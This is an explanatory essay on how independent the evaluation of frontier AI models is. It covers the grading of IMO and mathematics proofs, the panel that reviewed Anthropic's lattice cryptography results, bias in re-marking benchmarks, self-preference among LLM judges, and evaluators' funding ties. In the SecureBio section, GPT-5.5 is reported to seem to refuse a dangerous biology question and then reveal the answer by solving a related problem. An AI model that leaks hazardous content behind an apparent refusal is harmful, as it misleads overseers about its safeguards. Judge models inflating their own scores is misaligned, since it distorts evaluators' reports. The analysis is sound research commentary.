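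### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Each problem is worth seven points, so both companies reported a score of 35 out of 42, which was exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. Losing one point on any proof would have lowered the result to silver.

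Only Google officially entered the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the contest's coordinators, who settle the students' marks, graded its proofs using the same criteria as for students.

OpenAI ran its model on the problems itself and found its own markers. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently, and that scores became final once all three agreed. The statement doesn't name the medallists, mention pay or say how often they disagreed at first. If two markers give a proof seven points and the third gives it six, they have to discuss it until someone changes their score, because the rule requires consensus.

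Thang Luong, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, objected that nobody had graded OpenAI's proofs on the official guidelines, so its claim to a gold medal wasn't verifiable (TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*). His objection was reasonable. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick to mark, but a messy or unusual one requires coordinators to decide consistently how serious each gap is and how much credit to deduct. The coordinator found OpenAI's proofs oddly written, so they may have been the kind that most needs a shared standard.

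Both companies posted their proofs, so any mathematician can regrade them. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI's graders missed a serious error, but an official coordinator might still have deducted a point for presentation. Google's result is stronger evidence, mainly because Google couldn't choose its graders.

Good markers also can't tell from the answers whether the model had help. The coordinator wanted to see the exact prompts because a few extra words could make some of the problems much easier.

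### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance proof

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI approached mathematicians itself, and nine of them published a companion paper. The result was not part of a contest with its own coordinators.

Two OpenAI researchers asked one of the nine, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Litt is not involved with the company and that OpenAI solicited the commentary. The acknowledgements in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* list grants, fellowships and foundations, but no money from OpenAI.

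The paper provides fewer than nine independent checks. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the result in detail, and instead discussed what it meant for AI. Litt checked the proof but left judgment of its importance for geometry to people who knew the field better.

The nine mathematicians published a complete proof of their own, shorter and somewhat more general than the model's. This is more useful than a vote because another mathematician can follow the proof line by line without trusting OpenAI's choice of referees.

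The mathematicians' opinions on the proof's importance are harder to check, and OpenAI also chose which of them to quote. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI's announcement quotes that passage but leaves out the next paragraph, in which Bloom wrote that some people in the field might be a little disappointed because the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools. The announcement also quotes Gowers calling the result a milestone, but not his relief on learning that the model had found a counterexample instead of proving the conjecture. OpenAI linked to the full paper, so readers could find the omitted passages.

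OpenAI also chose what to send the referees. It had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the referees wrote about a success. A reader who wants to know how good the model is at mathematics needs to know how many problems it was tried on, though the failures don't make the proof any less correct.

### The panel on Anthropic's cryptography results

Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately shared results about it with several cryptographers. Unreleased Claude models had found these results. The main one was a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems faster, in theory, than any known method.

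Those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body whose 21 members come from universities and industry and serve in a personal capacity. Its website attracted attention on 29 November, when Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, linked to it. Weis then clarified that CIRG was independent and "not an Anthropic group", according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). CIRG published its assessment the next day, alongside Anthropic's papers.

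Anthropic therefore chose who saw the results first, although it also sent drafts to the US government (Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*). It is less clear who chose the group's members. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) doesn't discuss how they joined, whether anyone paid them or whether any had ties to Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the website didn't explain at launch how the group would select cases or publish its findings.

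None of this suggests that the verdict was wrong. CIRG concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptographic standards. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group shows its reasoning, and Anthropic released the papers, so other cryptographers can test the conclusion. CIRG used AI models to help estimate the computation required but doesn't name them, so Anthropic's own Claude models may have been used to assess Anthropic's work.

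The panel was also slightly less reassuring than the company, which is modest evidence of its independence. Anthropic reported that it had tried and failed to turn the attack into a practical threat to widely used systems. CIRG considered it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and urged standards bodies to prioritise alternatives based on different designs.

Experts in a field also have a stake in it. Chris Peikert, one of the 21, helped introduce the Ring-LWE problem, and the new attack affects some versions of it. People who have spent years building a field may hope that it survives, but they are also best able to find a flaw in an attack on it. Excluding them would reduce a panel's conflicts of interest but also remove much of its knowledge.

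Peikert had also published an article ten days earlier asking AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG repeated the request to report failures. If Anthropic's models had attacked twenty systems and failed to break nineteen, those nineteen results would be reassuring, but a panel that receives only the successful attack can't consider them.

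### First Proof, and what a proof checker can't decide

Developers had less control over the second round of First Proof, a series of exercises in unpublished mathematics, than over the first. In the first round, in early 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and developers could announce their own results. Google DeepMind reported that its system had solved six, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted, who disagreed about one of the six. In the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems and arranged the expert reviews, so developers could no longer choose which attempt to submit or which mathematicians to consult.

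Reviewing proofs takes a lot of expert time, but software can now do some of the work. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step of a proof written in it, so nobody needs to ask whether a referee was friendly, careless or tired. A person still has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the announced result.

A person also has to decide whether the result matters. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. Anthropic's lattice proofs passed a machine check in Lean, but that check didn't establish whether a bank should change its encryption. CIRG's main contribution was to answer that question, so the choice of panel would have mattered even if every proof were certain to be correct.

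### Professionals who compare AI work with human work

Most professional work can't be verified by checking a proof. OpenAI recruited and paid professionals with an average of 14 years' experience for GDPval, its test of tasks from 44 occupations. Some wrote tasks based on their work and completed them. Others from the same occupation then compared the unlabeled human and AI versions and chose the better one or declared a tie.

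OpenAI wrote the rules and paid the graders, but a grader who doesn't know which version is OpenAI's can't easily favour it, and a rival's model came first. Even with the labels removed, though, someone who uses ChatGPT every day may recognise its formatting.

Two human graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, compared with roughly 50% if they had tossed coins. Leaving ties aside, suppose that one version really is better and that each grader independently spots it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

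*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which gives *q* ≈ 0.82

Each grader would then be wrong about 18% of the time. Such errors pull every model's score towards 50%. A model whose work is better than the professional's on 20% of tasks would appear to win about 31%, because graders would mistakenly prefer it on some of the other 80%. Even honest, blinded judges can therefore make a weak model look closer to a professional than it is. But some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, and in those cases there is no single right verdict.

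### When only one model's marks are reopened

Official answers contain errors too, and correcting them can create a new bias. Suppose two equally good models take a 50-question test whose answer key is wrong on five questions. Each model answers 47 questions correctly, including those five, so each scores 42. An expert then re-marks model A's misses, finds the five errors and raises its score to 47. Nobody re-marks model B, so A now leads by five points even though every correction was right.

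Correcting the key and re-marking both models would restore the tie. But this can still leave a bias if the expert looks for errors in the key only among the questions A was marked wrong on. If A's answer matches an error in the key, it is marked correct and the expert never checks it, so B still loses the point if it answered that question correctly.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had to handle corrections of this kind in *TheoPhysEval*. They gave five AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, which specialists had supplied along with solutions. They asked for numbers that are easy to check and hard to guess, so that they wouldn't need a judge for each answer.

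GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have missed several more problems than its final score shows. The team took these problems back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the solutions, Astra's answers proved right in every case. Astra scored 49 out of 50, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 34.

In their account of the results, Chandra and colleagues describe this reopening only for Astra. If Opus hadn't received the same treatment, its three-problem deficit could be an artefact. But the account also explains all four of Opus's misses, and none looks like an error in the key:

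- No model solved one of the four, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve.
- On another, Opus took its starting data from a published paper instead of the question.
- It made a false claim about how fast a series converges.
- It repeatedly hit its output limit on the last one and gave no valid answer.

So somebody evidently examined Opus's failures as well. There can also be few hidden errors that hurt only Opus, because Astra's answers matched the corrected key on 49 problems and Astra was very unlikely to match a wrong number by luck. It could have made the same mistake as the specialist, though, which is more plausible than it sounds because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

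Astra's lead is weak evidence that it is better, because each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and Astra and Opus both scored 46 without web search.

One of the team's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, and the organisers invited specialists they knew. Gemini's third place does not suggest that these ties helped Google. The specialists also had to judge whether their own solutions were wrong, and several times they conceded that they were.

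The physics audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* was deliberately lopsided to save experts' time. On four of its six benchmarks, experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on in every attempt. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions as faulty. Removing those questions could take almost nothing off Sol's score, since it had failed them, while a rival might lose points it had earned on them. Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0, and its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.3 to 13.8.

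The selection would shift the results in that direction, but the other benchmarks don't confirm that it did. On two of them, the experts chose questions without regard to Sol's answers. After the audit, Sol's lead over Fable shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0 on CMT-Benchmark and grew from 3.7 to 9.3 on CritPt. There are few questions, and the CritPt scores before and after the audit come from different procedures. So the audit is good reason to distrust the original scores, but we can't tell from it how much the choice of questions helped Sol.

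Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5%, the lowest of the three models, to 90.2%, the highest. Most of that rise came from replacing the marking program rather than from dealing with faulty questions. Of 56 apparent errors that experts examined, 40 were correct answers that the program had rejected, often because Sol had written the same expression in a different form. The replacement raised all three models' scores, but Sol's rose most.

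### Blinding, random assignment, rubrics and appeals

The evidence for blinding comes mostly from other fields. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcomes in 21 medical trials. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured by the odds ratio. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found that reviewers at a computer science conference who could see authors' names were more favourable to papers from top companies, with about twice the odds of recommending acceptance. The names OpenAI and Google probably have a similar effect on people judging AI work.

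Blinding isn't always possible. The nine mathematicians whom OpenAI asked to look at a sudden solution to an 80-year-old problem were bound to know where it came from. Blinding would have been easier at the Olympiad, where someone could have retyped the models' proofs, mixed them with students' scripts and asked coordinators to mark them all, though the odd style of OpenAI's proofs might have identified them.

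Random assignment prevents a developer from choosing referees it expects to be sympathetic. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment with factory auditors in India, whose reports became more accurate when random assignment was combined with other reforms. Random assignment is harder in AI mathematics because the pool of referees is small. Few people could have checked the number theory in the unit distance proof quickly, and many of them know each other. A professional body could still draw two names at random from a list of twenty, which would be better than letting the developer choose.

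Rubrics fixed in advance stop judges from adjusting the standard to suit a preferred candidate. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess applicants for jobs such as police chief. They tended to treat whichever qualifications the applicant of the favoured sex had as the important ones. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex. This was a laboratory study of hiring, so it is better evidence for the principle than for the size of any effect on AI grading.

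A rubric also needs a procedure for changes. After its final runs, TheoPhysEval found that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, and it widened the marking key to allow for the choices the agents had made. That was sensible, but a team that favoured one model could use the same freedom to accept that model's interpretation and reject another's.

The case for symmetric appeals rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Any correction to the key should apply to every model, and the choice of questions to review shouldn't depend on which model missed them. This needn't take too much expert time, because experts check the key and not every model's answer. TheoPhysEval, for example, has 50 solutions, and a specialist could work through most of them in about a day each. If that is still too much, the organisers could review every question on which any leading model disagrees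 with the key, plus a random sample of the rest.

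## AI models as judges of other AI models

Specialists can re-mark 50 physics solutions in a few weeks, but a benchmark with thousands of long answers would take them far longer. Many evaluators therefore use AI models as judges. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two AI models to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

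An AI judge receives a question, one or more answers, and instructions for assessing them. Evaluators mostly use one of these methods:

- **Pairwise choice.** The judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- **Scoring.** The judge gives an answer a number, or checks it against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria.
- **Comparison with a reference.** The judge decides whether an answer matches one that an expert has already written.

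The most capable models tend to be the best judges, so the judge often comes from a company whose models are being compared. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking. Yang and colleagues used GPT and Gemini models as judges and tried to avoid this conflict by leaving both families out of the comparison. But two of the 20 models they compared were Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

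### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. One way to measure it is to take how often a judge favours its own outputs and subtract how often humans or other judges favour the same outputs. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and three judges compare the answers:

| Judge | Prefers A's answer | Prefers B's answer |
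|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 55 | 45 |
| Model A | 70 | 30 |
| Model B | 48 | 52 |

Model A's self-preference is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points, and model B's is 52 − 45 = 7 points. B's bias is smaller, but it changes the winner because the two models are close.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence of self-preference, which it found in leading models that judged news summaries. The models could also pick out their own text more often than chance. When the researchers trained them to be better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion, which suggested that this recognition caused the preference.

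Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference in much newer models. They gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks the other seven gave it.

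All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. The average places below are calculated from the study's win rates and rank differences:

| Model | Average place given by the other seven | Average place given by itself | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
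| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Terra would win if it were the only judge. It gave itself an average place of 1.44, so it must have ranked itself first on at least 56% of the questions, and no rival could average better than 1.56. The other judges placed Terra well behind Opus.

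The Qwen results are less convincing. A judge that ranked answers at random would give every model an average place of 4.5, so a careless judge tends to rank weak answers too high, including its own. Carelessness could explain the small effects for the two Qwen models, but not the results for Sol and Terra, which moved their own answers away from the middle and towards first place.

The rubric scores alone would have hidden Terra's bias toward its own answers. Terra scored them 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. But it evidently gave every model low scores, because it still ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors'.

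In simulated patient consultations, the average self-preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Doctors had not finished their own blinded review of the answers, so the study can't show which judge comes closest to expert opinion.

Not every AI judge favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges with trained human raters on 5,364 answers. After adjusting for the human ratings, it found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores.

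Yang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that their two AI judges had scored as nearly equal. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both display orders 74% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given one in both orders 43% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%, so it was biased against its own answers. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. These results depend on AI judges to decide which answers were equally good, but they are a reason to test each judge for this bias before correcting for it.

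### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model may prefer its own answer simply because the answer is better. In the Ansari study, Opus ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall.

Tasks with checkable answers can separate good judgement from bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics test, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

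Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 96% of its votes for itself are right, even though it also votes for itself in 80% of the pairs where its answer is wrong. A rival would therefore lose credit for four of the five pairs in which it beat the judge.

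AI judges can favour their own output even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked AI judges whether computer code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as a pass when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. It judged 97% of tests correctly, so this ratio comes from a small number of errors. On a simpler benchmark with rules such as "no commas", most judges' self-preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

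A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't understand the question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the other model's answer just as often, its choice of its own answer reflects poor judgement rather than self-preference.

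Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded this baseline. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong mathematics answers an average vote of 31%, but gave other models' wrong answers slightly more. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54%, 20 points more than it gave others', but this result comes from only 20 questions.

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's news summary experiment with this control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no self-preference and favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. The samples were small and an AI model decided which summaries were inferior, but the result considerably weakens the early evidence of self-preference.

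Several larger models still favoured themselves after the correction. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, had an excess of 23 points on MMLU. The control also doesn't explain the large effects for Sol and Terra, since confusion would have moved their own answers towards the middle of their rankings. All eight models rated their own answers more highly than the others did. Sol and Terra may have detected real strengths that the other judges missed, but it seems unlikely that each of the eight was the best judge of its own work.

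A more plausible explanation is that models prefer familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges could predict each word fragment of a related model's answer about twice as well as an unrelated model's. Accounting for this reduced the judges' estimated preference for related models by 61%. This is only a correlation, and some of what makes text predictable may also make it good. But if a developer's training shapes both how its model writes and what it scores highly as a judge, the model will favour that developer's style even if nobody intended it to.

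### Preference leakage

Developers often train models on text written by other models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge may also give higher marks to a "student" model trained on text written by the judge or by a closely related model. They called this preference leakage.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of a small Mistral model, each on the answers from one of these teacher models, and did the same with a Qwen model. The teachers then judged the student models against each other on two sets of test questions.

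The preference leakage score measures how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o says its student wins 62% of comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini puts the figure at 38%. The average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 12 points higher, or 24% of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 24%, so the score for the pair is 24%. The actual scores, averaged over the two sets of questions, were:

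| Teachers, who were also the judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage was large whenever Gemini was one of the teachers and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that neither judge has much basis for favoring its own student.

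The score was lower when the judge was a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with closely related judges, and to 2.8% with more distantly related judges from the same families. It also fell, to 5.2%, when the students were trained on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers instead of imitating the teachers' own answers.

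The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so this bias doesn't seem to depend on deliberate favouritism. But a simple program trained to tell the students apart was right 82% of the time, which means the answers did contain traces of their teachers.

The effect of leakage on real leaderboards is less clear. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they describe as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes. Three models are too few to be conclusive, and the two leaderboards also differ in other ways. Outsiders can rarely check for leakage because most developers don't disclose their training data.

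### How far rankings move when only the judge changes

The most direct test of a judge's influence is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this with four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both display orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the others' would have been misleading, because the answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than the others', while the Yi judge showed no such gap, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 points more support from their own judge. The average across the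 four families was 6.7 points. When one judge on a panel belonged to the same family as one of the two competitors, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of all four families. Panels drawn from a single family differed more often, on 22.1% of comparisons for Qwen and 58.3% for Gemma, though the Gemma judge mostly chose whichever answer came first.

Changing the judge can change a whole leaderboard too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared one Gemini judge with three Claude judges. On ArenaHard, whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena users, the Gemini judge and the Claude Sonnet judges disagreed about the order of roughly 18% to 29% of model pairs. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. This looks like self-preference, but some answers had been cut short, which may have affected the result. The judges agreed much more on AlpacaEval, another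 set of prompts.

In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges each ranked the same five models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and their rankings put three different models first. On a second benchmark, MindEval, only the weakest judge's top model differed from the full panel's.

Some rankings are more stable when the judge changes. When *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced its usual judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the models' scores changed more than the main ranking. But both judges come from OpenAI, so this swap could easily fail to reveal a preference for OpenAI's models.

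Judges can disagree because they differ in ability or taste, as well as because of self-preference. Whatever the cause, a large disagreement lets an evaluator pick the judge that ranks the evaluator's preferred model first, unless the evaluator has to name the judge before the test. None of these studies reports that anyone has picked a judge this way.

### Panels, blinding and other remedies

A common remedy for self-preference is a panel of judges from several developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Adding accurate judges helped more than adding judges from different families.

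A panel of competitors' models can still favour some of them. In the Ansari study, averaging all eight judges' rankings put Sol fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers would put Sonnet ahead, with an average rank of 4.5 against Sol's 4.7. A developer with no model on such a panel would be at a disadvantage, because a judge that moves its own model up the ranking moves a rival down. In a pairwise test, the evaluator can avoid this by excluding any judge related to either competitor.

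Large panels also add less independent information than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent votes they are worth is approximately

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With the same correlation, even 100 judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and no majority vote could have corrected those.

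Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, average self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding style seems more promising. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the student models' answers to remove their style, which cut preference leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing didn't help in their separate test against human verdicts. Rewriting may also remove the clarity that made an answer good, or add the rewriting model's style.

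Evaluators can also change how a judge reaches its verdict. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose between two answers on each of five qualities, including accuracy and logic, and this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. But when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for confusion, they found that reasoning did not consistently help, and some Qwen judges became more biased.

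The effect of answer order is easier to deal with than the effect of length. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study chose the first answer about 78% of the time, so an evaluator that always showed one company's model first would give it a large advantage. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this out. In the Ansari study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. Some longer answers are better, but a developer that knows an AI judge will decide the ranking has a reason to make its model wordier.

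The evaluator can also compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones and correct for the difference. In the example with models A and B, the evaluator would take 15 points off A's win rate whenever A is the judge. Li and colleagues tried a related method, using a separate set of examples to adjust the judge's verdicts. This reduced the bias towards GPT-4's students from 17.8 points to 7.3.

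Calibration requires a fair amount of human work. A sample of 100 human verdicts is too small to measure model B's seven-point bias, because the margin of error on a model's win rate is about 10 points. Human judges also disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues used verdicts from two annotators, who agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. A correction that works on one kind of task may also fail on another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, found such weak agreement between AI judges and human panels that it advises against using AI judges to rank models.

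An evaluator doesn't need an AI judge when a program can check the answer. Running the code would have avoided GPT-5's leniency towards its own failures in the Pombal study. Programs make mistakes too, as PHYBench's marking program did, but their errors are easier to find and fix. However, programs can't check many of the tasks on which people most want to compare models, such as giving medical advice. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

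## Money, careers and access that tie evaluators to developers

An evaluator's ties to developers are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to find out whether a particular finding would have been harsher without them. An evaluator can measure an AI judge's bias by giving the same answers to a different judge, but nobody can repeat SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 with a version of SecureBio that takes no money from OpenAI.

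### SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI paid SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the time, SecureBio was also waiting for a decision on a much larger grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which eventually gave it $17.2 million. The grant goes to SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. A separate AI division tests models.

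The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. SecureBio's AI division could therefore have an incentive to go easy on OpenAI's models to help its colleagues win their next grant. SecureBio replies that the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about models, and that its two divisions have separate leaders and budgets. The foundation asked to review SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies before making the grant.

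A Detection employee who helped arrange the grant thinks the GPT-5.5 report is the strongest evidence that these safeguards work. Talks about the grant had gone on for months without a final answer, and the AI division's leaders knew about them. The division still published a range of concerns. The most serious was that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous biology question, then revealed the answer by solving a closely related problem.

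This is good evidence that SecureBio doesn't simply hide bad news to protect a grant. The evidence is stronger because the AI division's leaders knew about the talks. A critical report from people unaware of the grant wouldn't show how they behave under pressure.

But the report is poor evidence against milder influence. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish serious criticism of a flawed model 95% of the time, a slightly lenient one 85% of the time, and a captured one, which puts its funding above everything else, 10% of the time. A reader who sees the criticism should multiply the odds that the evaluator is independent rather than captured by 9.5, but the odds that it is independent rather than slightly lenient by only about 1.1. The employee who defends the grant also worries most about a gradual drift towards leniency that nobody asks for, and invites readers to point out any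 report that seems unfairly kind or harsh to OpenAI.

The pressure in April may also have been weaker than it looks. The foundation had said it didn't want to influence SecureBio's work on models, so withdrawing the money after a critical report would have looked bad. SecureBio may feel more pressure when the grant comes up for renewal, because by then the Detection division will have staff and equipment that depend on the money.

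A better test would compare SecureBio's conclusions with those of an unpaid evaluator that examined the same model for the same risks. SecureBio could also compare its reports on developers that paid it with its reports on developers that didn't, although there are few reports so far and the models differ.

OpenAI's payment for the GPT-5.5 test was much smaller than a $17.2 million grant, but it is the more direct tie because it supports the division that writes the reports. SecureBio charges only its costs, so it has no profit to protect, though the fee may still help keep a testing team employed.

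### Fees, free models and investments

Evaluators disagree about which kinds of support from developers are acceptable. METR accepts free access to models but no fees, while Apollo Research asks for fees and refuses gifts.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and from many individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It also uses "significant free tokens" from developers. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it for free, according to METR (2026). That figure gives some idea of the scale of this free access, though METR's normal use could be higher or lower.

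Some free use is hard to avoid, since an unreleased model isn't on sale. But METR also uses the free tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them more like a donation. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to do less research or find the money elsewhere. METR acknowledges in a disclosure quoted by NPR that free computing and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

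METR has become stricter about donations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its head, Elizabeth Barnes, once said METR was open to donations from employees of AI developers, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now turns down any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer.

Apollo Research believes evaluators should earn a fair income from their work, as their counterparts in established industries do. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates. Apollo rejects any payment that depends on the outcome, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation whose models it tests or expects to test. Under that rule, it couldn't have accepted $17.2 million from OpenAI itself,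 though the rule doesn't specify whether it covers a foundation that owns a quarter of the company.

Apollo can profit from charging market rates, so it has more to lose than SecureBio when a paying customer leaves. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It considers this the best way to reduce extreme risks from AI. Whether the change weakens its independence depends on who owns the company and what they expect from it.

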